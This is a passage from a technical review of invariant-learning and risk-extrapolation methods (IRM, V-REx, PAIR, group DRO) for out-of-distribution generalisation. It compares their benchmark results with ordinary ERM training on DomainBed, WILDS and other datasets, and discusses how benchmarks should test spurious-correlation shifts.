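Chen and colleagues' own method, Pareto invariant risk minimisation (PAIR), treats the average training loss, the IRMv1 penalty and the V-REx penalty as three competing objectives. It searches for a Pareto optimal model, one for which no other model is at least as good on every objective and better on one. In the earlier two-bit example, the stable predictor and the one that IRMv1 selects both have an IRMv1 penalty of zero, but the stable one has the higher training loss, so it is not Pareto optimal on those two objectives alone. Adding the V-REx penalty, which is the variance of the risks, makes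 the stable predictor Pareto optimal because its variance is zero.

Adding up the objectives with fixed weights can still miss a good compromise. Suppose three models have (loss, penalty) values of (0, 1), (0.6, 0.6) and (1, 0). All three are Pareto optimal, but no fixed weight on the penalty selects the second. Its weighted sum is lower than the first model's only if the weight is above 1.5, and lower than the third's only if the weight is below 0.67. PAIR instead adapts the weights during training, which also reduces the need to tune the penalty strength and the length of the warm-up.

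Chen and colleagues report that IRMv1 performed well on six WILDS datasets when trained with this optimiser, and that choosing among trained models by the same trade-off improved results by up to 10% on three DomainBed datasets. But PAIR alone does not solve the problem of memorisation. A network that fits every training example perfectly has zero loss and incurs neither penalty, so it is also Pareto optimal.

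### Smaller batches

Early experiments with IRM and REx on Colored MNIST computed every update from all 50,000 training images. Zhang and colleagues argue that this makes it harder to escape poor solutions, because the updates lack the random variation that small batches provide. When they switched from full batches to batches of about 1,000, average accuracy across seven methods rose from 67.0% to 68.4%, and REx's accuracy rose from 67.4% to 68.4%. Three techniques designed to improve training with large batches helped less, and the best averaged 67.6%.

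The gains are small, but they narrow the gap between the seven methods. The best and worst were 2.5 points apart with full batches and only 1.1 points apart with small batches. Much of the apparent difference between penalties on this dataset therefore came from how the researchers optimised them.

Batches can also be too small for V-REx, because random differences between them make the risks look unequal. With two environments and n images from each, this noise adds s²/(2n) on average to the variance of the risks, where s² is the variance of the loss between images. If the risks are error rates, s² is about 0.19 for a model that uses only shape. With 500 images per environment, the noise then adds about 0.0002, much less than the 0.0025 that relying on colour would add. With 32 images per environment, it adds about 0.003, which is more than relying on colour would add.

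### Extrapolating the IRMv1 penalty

Yoshida and Slavakis apply the idea behind REx to the IRMv1 penalty instead of the risk. Unlike the risk, the IRMv1 penalty of a mixture of environments is not the same mixture of their penalties, because it averages the derivative over examples and then squares it. Yoshida and Slavakis square each example's derivative first and then average:

J_e = E[(∂ℓ(w·f_θ(X), Y)/∂w at w = 1)²].

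J_e is never smaller than the original penalty. The first method, mm-IRMv1, penalises the worst weighted sum of the J_e and, like MM-REx, allows negative weights. The second, v-IRMv1, penalises the sum of the J_e plus a multiple of their variance, as in V-REx.

Squaring before averaging prevents overconfidence on some examples from cancelling underconfidence on others. This cancellation caused IRMv1 to fail in the two-bit example. But unavoidable noise also increases J_e. In Yoshida and Slavakis's first experiment, Y is the sum of five causes plus noise with variance 1, and the scale of the causes differs between environments. With squared error, the correct causal model has a J_e of 0.8 when that scale is 0.2 and 80 when it is 2, although its IRMv1 penalty is zero in both environments. The new penalties therefore penalize the correct model too. They also vanish in a network that fits every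 example, because the bound on the IRMv1 penalty applies to each example separately.

The experiment also gave the model five effects of Y and tested three pairs of training environments. The table shows the mean squared error of the weights on the causes. A model that gave the causes zero weight would have an error of 1.

| Scales in training | IRMv1 | v-IRMv1 | mm-IRMv1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 2 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.22 |
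| 0.2 and 1 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| 0.2 and 0.6 | 1.42 | 1.15 | 1.01 |

Both methods had lower error than IRMv1 in every row, and mm-IRMv1 had the lowest. The differences in the first row are smaller than the variation between runs. In the last row, where the environments are most alike, no method did better than a predictor that ignores the causes.

Yoshida and Slavakis then trained ResNet-18, an image network with about 11 million parameters. On Colored MNIST, accuracy was 30.9% for ERM, 64.7% for IRMv1, 66.8% for mm-IRMv1 and 68.1% for v-IRMv1. Over the last 50 epochs, the IRMv1 penalty came close to zero. The penalties for mm-IRMv1 and v-IRMv1 did not fall as far, and their test accuracy stayed higher. This fits the account of vanishing penalties, but IRMv1 was still more than twice as accurate as ERM, so its penalty had clearly influenced what this much larger network learned.

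The ranking of the two new methods, v-IRMv1 and mm-IRMv1, reversed between the small model and the large one. Yoshida and Slavakis attribute this to the abrupt jumps between environments that mm-IRMv1 shares with MM-REx, which can destabilise the training of a large network. On PACS, which has no deliberately added misleading feature, v-IRMv1 reached 75.9% and mm-IRMv1 72.7%, while ERM reached 76.7%. Bayesian IRM and another recent variant also failed to beat ERM on PACS when the same extrapolation was added to them.

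## How the methods compare with ordinary training on benchmarks

These methods also fail to beat ERM on datasets other than PACS. Before 2020 it was hard to tell how general the problem was, because each new method was tested with its own datasets, network and tuning. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built the DomainBed suite to compare methods under identical conditions, and found that ERM did about as well as any of them.

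### DomainBed

DomainBed holds out one environment of a dataset for testing, trains on the others, and repeats this for every environment. For each method and test environment, it draws 20 random combinations of settings, such as the learning rate and penalty strength, and trains a model with each. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ran the whole study three times with new random choices, so their error bars include variation from the random search. The first release covered nine methods and required training 45,900 networks.

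Someone then has to select one of the 20 models, and DomainBed offers three rules for this:

- Training-domain validation sets aside 20% of the data from each training environment and selects the model with the highest accuracy on all of these data together. This assumes that the test environment resembles the training environments.
- Leave-one-domain-out validation trains with each combination of settings on all but one of the training environments and measures accuracy on the one left out. After doing this for each training environment, it selects the settings with the best average and retrains on all of them. This assumes that training and test environments come from one population.
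- Test-domain validation, also called oracle selection, uses data from the test environment itself. Developers have no such data, so Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider it a valid way to benchmark. They limit its advantage by allowing only the final checkpoint of each model.

Under each rule, no method exceeded ERM's average accuracy over the seven datasets by more than one point. This was also true in a later version with fourteen methods, where Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found no statistically significant improvement over ERM.

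The table gives accuracy in per cent with training-domain validation. The V-REx figures come from *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* and cover only the four datasets that needed the least compute.

| Dataset | What differs between environments | ERM | IRM | Group DRO | V-REx |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | Link between colour and label | 52.0 | 51.8 | 52.0 | 52.1 |
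| Rotated MNIST | Angle of the digits | 98.0 | 97.9 | 98.1 | – |
| VLCS | Source of the photographs | 77.4 | 78.1 | 77.2 | 77.9 |
| PACS | Style of picture | 85.7 | 84.4 | 84.1 | 85.8 |
| OfficeHome | Style of picture | 67.5 | 66.6 | 66.9 | 66.7 |
| Terra Incognita | Camera location | 47.2 | 47.9 | 47.0 | – |
| DomainNet | Style of picture | 41.2 | 35.7 | 33.7 | – |

Averaged over the four datasets, V-REx is within 0.1 points of ERM. Its 0.1-point lead on PACS is well within the standard errors of 0.5 and 0.6. *ADRMX* (2023) reproduces a later set of DomainBed results in which V-REx scores 84.9% on PACS. Repeating the experiment therefore changed V-REx's score by more than its original lead over ERM.

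The network and training recipe affect accuracy far more than the penalty does. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compiled older published results, including an average of 71.1% for REx on PACS, almost 15 points below its DomainBed score. They attribute ERM's strong results to a larger network (ResNet-50), heavy data augmentation and careful tuning, which probably explain most of the improvement in REx too.

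Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that most of the methods can easily tie with ERM by imitating it, for example with a penalty strength of zero. The benchmark therefore tests whether the penalty improves on ERM. They advise practitioners to use either ERM or CORAL, which matches the means and covariances of features across environments and had the highest average score.

### The losses on DomainNet

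The penalties clearly reduced accuracy on only one dataset in the suite, DomainNet, which contains clip art, infographics, paintings, quick drawings, photographs and sketches. *Explainability-aided Domain Generalization for Image Classification* (2021) reports average accuracies of 40.9% for ERM, 33.9% for IRM, 33.6% for V-REx and 33.3% for group DRO. V-REx's 7.3-point loss on DomainNet lowers its average across the seven datasets by about one point.

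V-REx's results also varied much more between runs. With photographs held out, it reached 49.6% with a standard error of 4.9 points, compared with 59.6% and 0.1 for ERM. V-REx with a weak enough penalty is almost the same as ERM, so these results suggest that the 20 random draws of settings often included no good combination of a weak penalty and a suitable learning rate. V-REx has more settings to tune than ERM, so the same number of trials covers them less thoroughly. However, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that running more than 20 trials did not improve results significantly, which is evidence against this explanation.

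Another possible cause is that some styles are harder to classify than others. V-REx treats a difference in difficulty as a sign of instability, and group DRO concentrates on the hardest style. This could explain why group DRO comes closest to ERM's accuracy (17.5% against 18.8%) when infographics, on which ERM does badly, are held out and so cannot dominate group DRO's training. With paintings held out, group DRO is almost 13 points behind.

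### Two scores for V-REx on Colored MNIST

V-REx scores 52.1% on Colored MNIST in DomainBed but 68.7% in the original experiment by Krueger and colleagues. They tested on one environment, where colour disagrees with the label in 90% of images, and used test data to choose the settings. DomainBed's score is an average over three held-out environments, and its settings were chosen without test data.

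The next table separates the effects of averaging and selection, using the per-environment results that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz published for ERM, IRM and group DRO. Each column gives the percentage accuracy on one held-out environment, where colour disagrees with the label in 10%, 20% or 90% of images.

| Selection rule | Method | 10% held out | 20% held out | 90% held out | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
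| Training-domain | ERM | 72.7 | 73.2 | 10.0 | 52.0 |
| Training-domain | IRM | 72.0 | 73.2 | 10.1 | 51.8 |
| Training-domain | Group DRO | 72.7 | 73.1 | 10.0 | 52.0 |
| Leave-one-domain-out | ERM | 46.0 | 46.6 | 10.0 | 34.2 |
| Leave-one-domain-out | IRM | 49.3 | 49.5 | 10.0 | 36.3 |
| Leave-one-domain-out | Group DRO | 36.7 | 49.9 | 10.2 | 32.2 |
| Test-domain | ERM | 72.3 | 73.1 | 30.0 | 58.5 |
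| Test-domain | IRM | 72.7 | 72.8 | 65.2 | 70.2 |
| Test-domain | Group DRO | 73.3 | 72.9 | 37.4 | 61.2 |

Two of the three held-out environments are easy. If the 20% environment is held out, colour disagrees with the label in 10% of images in one training environment and 90% in the other. In the pooled data, colour then matches the label half the time and doesn't help predict it, so even ERM learns to use shape. Holding out the 10% environment has nearly the same effect. Only holding out the 90% environment tests whether a method can resist a misleading colour.

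Averaging does not explain V-REx's lower score, because its average would be 71.5% if it matched ERM in the two easy cases and reached 68.7% in the hard one. Averaging makes the hard-case results look better than they are, since the methods average about 52% overall but reach only about 10% in the hard case.

The drop comes from model selection. In the hard case, a model that follows colour is right on about 85% of the validation images from the training environments, while one that follows shape is right on at most 75%. Training-domain validation therefore selects the colour model even if the search has also produced a good shape model. This happened with IRM. From the same 20 trained networks per run, training-domain validation chose models with 10.1% accuracy in the hard case, while test-domain validation chose models with 65.2%. V-REx's average of 52.1% is what we would expect if the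 same thing happened with V-REx.

Leave-one-domain-out validation fails for a different reason. Suppose the 10% environment is held out for testing. The rule then trains a model on the 20% environment alone, where following colour is the best simple strategy, and validates it on the 90% environment, where that strategy is right 10% of the time. When the two environments swap roles, a model that learns the reversed colours is right 20% of the time. A model that has learned nothing is right 50% of the time, so the rule tends to select settings under which models barely learn. This probably explains why so many accuracies in the table are close to 50%. The rule also can't tune V-REx here, because each model trains on only one environment and the variance of a single risk is zero whatever the value of β.

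The two experiments also differ in batch size. DomainBed uses batches of fewer than 512 images, which makes invariance harder to learn, according to *How Does Distribution Matching Help Domain Generalization* (2024). This cannot have mattered much for IRM, at least, because its 65.2% in the hard case is close to the 66.9% that Krueger and colleagues reported with the original setup.

### WILDS

DomainBed's environments are mostly different image styles, and developers seldom need a model to generalise across those. The WILDS datasets come from real applications, and Koh and colleagues chose only shifts that clearly reduce a standard model's performance. They compared ERM with CORAL, IRM and group DRO, but not with V-REx.

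Three of the datasets show the range of results:

- In iWildCam, the model has to identify species at new camera locations. The score is macro F1, which combines missed animals and false identifications and gives rare species the same weight as common ones.
- In Camelyon17, the model has to detect tumours on tissue slides from a hospital it has not seen.
- In CivilComments, the model has to recognise toxic comments. The score is accuracy on the worst of several groups, which depend on the demographic identities that the comments mention. All of these groups also occur in training.

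The table gives scores on a scale from 0 to 100, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets.

| Dataset | ERM | Group DRO | IRM | CORAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 31.0 (1.3) | 23.9 (2.1) | 15.1 (4.9) | 32.8 (0.1) |
| Camelyon17 | 70.3 (6.4) | 68.4 (7.3) | 64.2 (8.1) | 59.5 (7.7) |
| CivilComments | 56.0 (3.6) | 70.0 (2.0) | 66.3 (2.1) | 65.6 (1.3) |

Group DRO beat ERM by 14 points on CivilComments and scored lower on the other nine WILDS datasets. CivilComments is the only one of the ten whose test data contain no new environments. The test only changes the emphasis on known groups, which is the situation group DRO is designed for. Even there, its score of 70.0% is far below ERM's average accuracy of 92.2% over all comments. IRM and CORAL also did well there, but Koh and colleagues attribute this to their implementation, which showed the model more examples from the minority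 groups.

On some other datasets, these methods are much less accurate than ERM. On RxRx1, where the model has to recognise genetic changes in images of cells from new experimental batches, accuracy was 29.9% for ERM, 23.0% for group DRO and 8.2% for IRM. On Camelyon17, results vary too much between runs to rank the three methods.

ERM's results leave plenty of room for improvement. On a dataset of wheat photographs, for example, a network trained with ERM on images from one part of the world scored 49.6% on images from another. When Koh and colleagues replaced some of the training images with images from the test regions, the score rose to 63.3%. The network could therefore do better, but neither ERM nor group DRO, the only alternative they tried on this dataset, achieved this without images from the test regions. Group DRO did worse than ERM.

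### Later comparisons

Results since then are mixed, and the clearest gains come from small datasets. *On the Connection between Invariant Learning and Adversarial Training for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Xin, Wang and colleagues, 2022) compiles results for smaller networks on three image datasets. One of them, NICO, shows objects in varying contexts, such as cats on grass, and has a separate environment for model selection. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

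| Dataset | ERM | V-REx | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NICO | 72.1 | 71.5 | 73.3 | 71.0 |
| PACS | 81.5 | 81.8 | 81.1 | 80.4 |
| Terra Incognita | 42.6 | 40.7 | 42.0 | 36.8 |

Group DRO scores below ordinary training on PACS and Terra Incognita by several times the error bars. No other shortfall is that large relative to the error bars. On NICO, the differences are within the error bars, although the penalties should help most there because the context is misleading.

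Results on molecules are similar. GOOD's *Leaderboard*, which ranks methods for graph data, includes four kinds of shift in a dataset of molecules tested against HIV. V-REx scored below ERM on all four, by 0.2 to 0.7 points, and group DRO by 1.0 to 2.1 points. IRM scored slightly above ERM on two, slightly below it on one, and failed to train properly on the fourth. Standard deviations over ten runs were about 1 to 4 points, so most of these gaps could be due to chance.

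Fishr, a method related to V-REx, has done better. Ramé, Dancette and Cord (2021) report that it beat ERM on all five DomainBed datasets of real images. Fishr's penalty on gradient variances includes something close to the V-REx penalty. For a classifier trained with the log loss, an example's gradient with respect to the last layer's bias is the predicted probability minus the label. The average square of this gradient is the model's mean squared error, so matching it across environments means matching a kind of risk. Fishr also matches many other gradient components, so its success may have little to do with equal risks.

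The most favourable recent results for all three objectives come from wearable sensors. In *Human Heterogeneity Invariant Stress Sensing*, Xiao, Sharma and colleagues (2025) trained models to detect stress from wristband measurements such as heart rate and skin temperature. They used data from 32 healthy volunteers doing set tasks in a laboratory and treated each person as an environment. The test groups included people with opioid use disorder, recorded before or after their daily dose of medication, as well as nurses at work and two patients in daily life. The table gives balanced accuracy in per cent, where guessing scores 50.

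| Test group | ERM | V-REx | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New healthy volunteers | 76.7 | 77.4 | 79.4 | 77.7 |
| Patients before their dose | 65.4 | 63.3 | 67.5 | 66.0 |
| Patients after their dose | 68.8 | 72.0 | 70.4 | 73.2 |
| Nurses at work | 57.0 | 57.7 | 58.8 | 58.5 |
| Two patients in daily life | 51.6 | 55.6 | 52.8 | 56.7 |

Xiao and colleagues also trained on the patients' data and on a public dataset. Counting these experiments, their tables allow 12 comparisons on groups unlike the training group. IRM and group DRO beat ERM in all 12 and V-REx in 10, with average gains of 2.8, 3.3 and 2.6 points. (This leaves out one test in which V-REx's score of 22.6% looks like a misprint. In that test, IRM lost 4.6 points to ERM and group DRO was level with it.)

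These gains are more consistent than any on DomainBed or WILDS. One reason may be that a penalty has 32 people to compare here, rather than three styles of picture, although some WILDS datasets have far more environments and show no such benefit. The evidence is also limited, because the 12 comparisons reuse the same few test groups, two of which had only 14 and 15 recording sessions, and the daily-life data come from two people.

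A simpler change to ERM worked just as well. Removing the least important half of the network's weights and retraining raised ERM's average over the two patient groups in the table from 67.1% to 70.0%, compared with 69.6% for group DRO, 68.9% for IRM and 67.7% for V-REx. The best result, 75.0%, came from the method Xiao and colleagues proposed, which combines IRM with a different way of removing weights. Replacing IRM with V-REx or group DRO made that method less accurate.

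### Does model selection favour ERM?

Defenders of these objectives can reply that training-domain validation is biased towards ERM. It selects models for accuracy on the pooled training environments, which ERM maximises, while V-REx is designed to give up some of that accuracy. The Colored MNIST results show that this bias exists and can hide a gain of more than 50 points.

If the bias also explained the results on the other datasets, changing the rule should improve the penalties' accuracy there. The table gives average accuracy (%) over the other six DomainBed datasets, calculated from the first release.

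| Selection rule | ERM | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain | 69.5 | 68.4 | 67.8 |
| Leave-one-domain-out | 68.7 | 67.3 | 66.8 |
| Test-domain | 70.7 | 69.0 | 69.6 |

ERM leads under every model-selection rule, including test-domain validation, which uses test data. Much of its lead comes from DomainNet. Without that dataset, group DRO and ERM are about equal under test-domain validation (76.7% and 76.6%), and IRM is a point behind. *Explainability-aided Domain Generalization for Image Classification* reports that V-REx's accuracy on DomainNet fell from 33.6% to 30.1% when test data was used for model selection. This may be because test-domain validation considers only the last checkpoint.

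Selecting models with test data can also help ERM. On Terra Incognita, it raised ERM's accuracy from 47.2% to 52.7%, a larger improvement than any of the penalties achieved on that dataset. Better ways of selecting models would therefore be valuable, but would not necessarily change which method ranks first.

WILDS is further evidence against the reply, because Koh and colleagues did not select models on the training environments. For iWildCam, they used a validation set from a third group of cameras, separate from those in the training and test sets. Selecting models this way should favor those that cope with new cameras, yet IRM and group DRO still did much worse than ERM. The bias in selection therefore explains the result on Colored MNIST but not the failure to beat ERM on other datasets. These results don't show whether those datasets contain the kind of shift that the penalties address.

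Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also argue that a method without a selection rule is incomplete, so its inventors can't blame poor results on the rule the benchmark used. Krueger and colleagues proposed a selection rule of tuning the penalty on a different dataset, as they did for their simulated robots. This works only if the two datasets need similar settings.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also mention a proposal to select models by the training objective, including the penalty, on validation data. On Colored MNIST, the V-REx objective would favour the shape model only if β were above 80. The developer would have to fix β before comparing models, and the right value depends on how far the colours will shift in the test environment.

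## Whether the benchmarks can reveal a benefit

V-REx and IRM can only improve on ERM when the link between some feature and the label changes. Their failure to beat ERM could therefore mean that the penalties don't work, or that most benchmarks don't include such changes.

### New inputs and changed links

In *OoD-Bench*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2021) measured which kinds of shift the common datasets contain. They distinguish two kinds, both concerning features that do not determine the label. Diversity shift comes from features that occur in only one of the training and test sets, such as a new drawing style. Correlation shift comes from features that occur in both but relate differently to the label, such as colour in Colored MNIST. If z is the value of such a feature, with distribution p in training and q in testing, then

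D_div = ½ Σ |p(z) − q(z)|, over values of z that occur in only one of the two sets, and

D_cor = ½ Σ √(p(z) q(z)) Σ_y |p(y given z) − q(y given z)|, over values that occur in both.

Integrals replace the sums over z for continuous features. Both measures run from 0 to 1. If every test image has a style that never occurs in training, D_div is 1. If colour disagrees with the label in 10% of training images and 90% of test images, D_cor is 0.8.

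Nobody can list all the features of a photograph, so Ye and colleagues train a network to predict an example's environment from its input and label. To do this, the network has to extract features that differ between environments, which the researchers then use to estimate the two measures. On coloured digits, where the true values are known, the estimates were somewhat low, at 0.67 for a true value of 0.8 and 0.34 for 0.4. On photographs, they can be very noisy. The diversity estimate for Camelyon17 was 1.07 ± 0.80, although the maximum is 1. The estimates are good enough to sort most datasets by kind of shift, but not to rank them precisely.

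| Dataset | Diversity shift | Correlation shift |
|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | 1.07 | 0.00 |
| Terra Incognita | 0.92 | 0.00 |
| PACS | 0.81 | 0.00 |
| DomainNet | 0.43 | 0.08 |
| OfficeHome | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| NICO | 0.11 | 0.24 |
| CelebA | 0.02 | 0.29 |
| Colored MNIST | 0.00 | 0.55 |

Ye and colleagues also describe VLCS as a diversity-shift dataset, though they did not measure its shift. Most of DomainBed therefore tests models on new kinds of pictures, as does Camelyon17 from WILDS.

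They then compared 16 methods on seven of these datasets. A method gains a point for each dataset where its accuracy is above ERM's error bar and loses a point where it is below. The table gives these scores, with accuracy in per cent on the two correlation-shift datasets not covered earlier. (The earlier figures for NICO, PACS and Terra Incognita match this study's.)

| Method | Score, four diversity datasets | Score, three correlation datasets | Colored MNIST | CelebA |
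|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0 | 0 | 29.9 | 87.2 |
| V-REx | −1 | +1 | 56.3 | 87.3 |
| IRM | −1 | 0 | 60.2 | 85.4 |
| Group DRO | −1 | +1 | 32.5 | 87.5 |

This is weak evidence that the benchmarks are to blame. V-REx and group DRO beat ERM only under correlation shift, but both earned their point on Colored MNIST alone, where Ye and colleagues selected models with test data. The score also gives V-REx's 26-point lead there the same weight as group DRO's lead of less than 3 points.

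The benchmark's design may also explain why V-REx did not beat ERM on NICO. In Ye and colleagues' version, the background (forest or grass for animals, snow or beach for vehicles) indicates the right class in 97.6% of images in one training environment and 95.1% in the other, but in only 10% of test images.

The two training environments may be too alike. The error rates of a model that follows the background differ by 2.4 points between them, compared with 10 points for colour in Colored MNIST. The 2.4-point gap adds only 0.00015 to the variance of the risks. With 32 images from each environment in a batch, chance differences add about 20 times as much for a model that is wrong a quarter of the time. CelebA has a similar weakness, because gender is misleading in 3.8% of training images in one environment and 7.6% in the other. A benchmark can therefore contain the right shift at test time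 even though its training environments give V-REx almost nothing to learn from.

### Accuracy on the line

Another argument about the benchmarks starts from *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021), which compared many models that differed in architecture, settings, amount of data and length of training. A model's accuracy on data like its training data predicted its accuracy on shifted data very closely. This held for variants of two standard image collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and for two WILDS datasets, iWildCam and the satellite images of FMoW. The correlation was weaker on Camelyon17 and on some artificial distortions.

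The relation is a straight line only on a probit scale, which converts each accuracy to a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. For example, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) cites one explanation for the relation, that many benchmarks contain only mild shifts.

Colored MNIST shows why a severe shift can break the pattern. Suppose a model classifies a fraction *a* of the images by colour and the rest by shape. Its accuracy is 75 + 10*a* per cent on the pooled training data and 75 − 65*a* per cent in the test environment. Each percentage point of training accuracy gained by relying more on colour therefore lowers test accuracy by 6.5 points.

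Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that a benchmark showing accuracy on the line cannot test robustness to spurious features. They derive conditions under which a shift reveals a model's reliance on such features, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when these conditions hold. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* describes a similar condition more simply, requiring that the shift reverse the spurious correlation or weaken its signal enough.

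In the colour example, "enough" means that colour disagrees with the label in more than 25% of test images. Colour is then a worse guide than shape, so relying on it lowers test accuracy. If the share of disagreement is d, test accuracy is 75 + (25 − 100d)a per cent. At d = 20%, colour is less reliable than in the pooled training data, where it disagrees with the label in 15% of images, but following it still raises test accuracy.

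Salaudeen and colleagues audited leading OOD datasets, and most failed this test because they still showed accuracy on the line. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) reports that the audit covered datasets from DomainBed and WILDS, and that the team found spurious correlations to be a concern in the CivilComments text data. For future benchmarks, Salaudeen and colleagues recommend looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that change a correlation without any action by the researchers.

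This argument is weaker than it seems, because whether a line appears depends on which models the researchers compare. Suppose every model in a Colored MNIST study classifies half the images by colour, and the models differ only in how well they recognise shape. Better shape recognition raises accuracy in both environments, so the points form a perfect rising line, even though each model's accuracy falls by 37.5 percentage points when the link between colour and label reverses. A line is evidence against a benchmark only if the models differ in how much they rely on the spurious feature.

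The absence of a line can also have more than one cause. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy data combined with irrelevant "nuisance" features can make the correlation negative. A dataset may therefore break the pattern because models memorise its wrong labels, which is a different problem from the one REx addresses.

A rising line can also hide opposite effects within one test set. If relying more on the background raises accuracy by 10 points on 60% of the test images and lowers it by 10 points on the other 40%, overall accuracy still rises by 2 points. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces OODSelect, a gradient-based method that searches for subsets on which models with higher ordinary accuracy do worse. In widely used benchmarks, it found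 such subsets, some containing more than half of the test data. A search like this can pick out some examples by chance, but the images in these subsets also shared recognisable content, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

### How often do links reverse in practice?

The opposing view is that the lack of reversed correlations in most benchmarks is evidence that such reversals are rare in practice. Many of these datasets, particularly those in WILDS, come from real applications. If helpful features rarely become harmful with new cameras or hospitals, a method that helps only when they do has little practical use. It may also lower accuracy by discarding features that would have worked. In the earlier example with randomly drawn environments, ignoring colour raised average accuracy only if reversed environments made up more than about 19% of the population.

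The dataset paper *NICO++* (2023) presents its low concept shift and high covariate shift as an advantage for evaluation. If the correct label for the same input changes between training and testing, a low score may reflect an impossible task rather than a poor method. This objection to concept shift does not apply when the relation between spurious features and the label changes, as long as the stable features still determine the best answer.

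The evidence that reversals are rare is limited, because these benchmarks are not a random sample of the settings where people use models. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* reports several real datasets where models that are more accurate before the shift tend to be less accurate after it, and attributes the absence of such cases from earlier studies to flawed methods. Correlation shift may also be hard to see. Ye and colleagues estimated it at 0.49 between ImageNet and ImageNet-V2, two sets of photographs that look almost the same to people.

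Some uses also make a shift in the link nearly certain. Stanford HAI describes a 2019 study of a model trained to find collapsed lungs in chest images. Many of the positive images showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after making the diagnosis, and the model learned to look for the tube. Undiagnosed patients have no tube, and they need the model most. The model would routinely fail on them, and no average over typical hospitals would show how much that matters.

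### Varying the link by degrees

Controlled tests can show how large a change has to be before it does harm. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (Tan, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) runs such tests on text whose source is linked to its label. For example, one clinic may deliberately collect notes that mention substance abuse while another contributes ordinary notes. A model trained on both can learn to recognise each clinic's writing habits instead of the mentions. If the first clinic later sends ordinary notes too, such a model will overestimate substance abuse there.

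The main experiments use three text collections: notes labelled for drug abuse, hospital records labelled by whether the patient died, and online posts labelled for hate speech. Each collection has two sources. In training, about 20% of texts from one source are positive and 80% from the other, so the source alone predicts the label 80% of the time. Tan and colleagues resample the test data to vary this link from slightly stronger than in training, to absent, to completely reversed, while each label and each source stays at 50% of the data.

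Worst-group accuracy under ERM fell steadily as the link moved away from its training value. A linear fit on the logarithm of the ratio between the two sources' positive rates explained 86%, 94% and 97% of the variation on the three collections. Much of this regularity follows from the design, because all the test sets mix the same four kinds of text (two labels from each of two sources) in different proportions. A fixed model's accuracy on each source must therefore change linearly with those proportions.

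Suppose a model is right on 90% of texts that fit the training pattern and 50% of those that don't. Its accuracy is 82% on the training mix, 70% when there is no link and 58% when the link is fully reversed. A model that ignores the source and is right on 75% of all texts does worse on the training mix, but does better once fewer than 62.5% of texts fit the pattern.

Accuracy on the training mix did not predict accuracy after the reversal. This is weaker evidence against "accuracy on the line" than it seems, because the comparison used five runs of one set-up per collection, whereas Miller and colleagues compared very different models. ERM still failed after the reversal even when the reversed test data were used to choose when to stop training.

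The next table gives worst-group accuracy (%) after the link reverses. Upsampling repeats examples from the rarer combinations of source and label, and downsampling discards examples from the common ones. With either method, the source no longer predicts the label in training.

| Method | Drug abuse | Patient deaths | Hate speech | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 83 | 37 | 51 | 57 |
| Group DRO | 84 | 36 | 50 | 57 |
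| IRM | 85 | 40 | 51 | 59 |
| DFR | 85 | 35 | 58 | 60 |
| Upsampling | 87 | 47 | 58 | 64 |
| Downsampling | 87 | 47 | 61 | 65 |

Resampling also helped consistently when Tan and colleagues replaced the source with the patient's sex, the race mentioned in a comment or the genre of a text. IRM's advantage over ERM is small compared with the variation between runs. The toolkit does not include V-REx.

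These results come from the kind of test required, one that reverses a link, and they count against IRM and group DRO. But the test is still unfair to the penalties if each source serves as one environment, as the toolkit's set-up implies. A model that recognises only the source is then wrong on 20% of texts in both environments, so its risks are equal and the V-REx penalty would be zero. The IRM penalty would also be zero, because the model's 80% confidence matches its accuracy in both. Neither penalty discourages the model from using the link, because the link doesn't change within the training data. Resampling avoids this problem by using the labels and sources to remove the link.

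A developer who knows the source of every text and can see that the source is linked to the label should therefore try resampling first. Penalties would be more useful when the misleading feature is unknown but its link to the label differs between environments.

### A test that both sides could accept

The dispute is about both whether the penalties help when a link changes and how often links change by enough to matter, and these questions need different evidence.

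An experiment can answer the question about the penalties if it uses real images or text with a misleading feature that the researchers can identify but the training methods cannot. The feature should be clearly more reliable in some training environments than in others. If a model that relies on it makes errors on 10% of examples in one environment and 30% in another, the variance of its risks is 0.01, about 50 times the variance that chance adds with 500 examples per environment. No training environment should reverse the feature's link to the label, because that makes the task too easy. When *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) added a second environment with reversed colours to Colored MNIST, the standard methods' accuracy in their worst environment came much closer to their median.

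The test sets should then vary the link by degrees, as DeconDTN does, and also include new kinds of input with the link unchanged. Ye and colleagues recommend testing both kinds of shift because no method they tried consistently beat ERM on both. The baselines should include ERM and resampling, and resampling should use only information that the other methods also have. Every method should be tuned with the same search budget and without test data.

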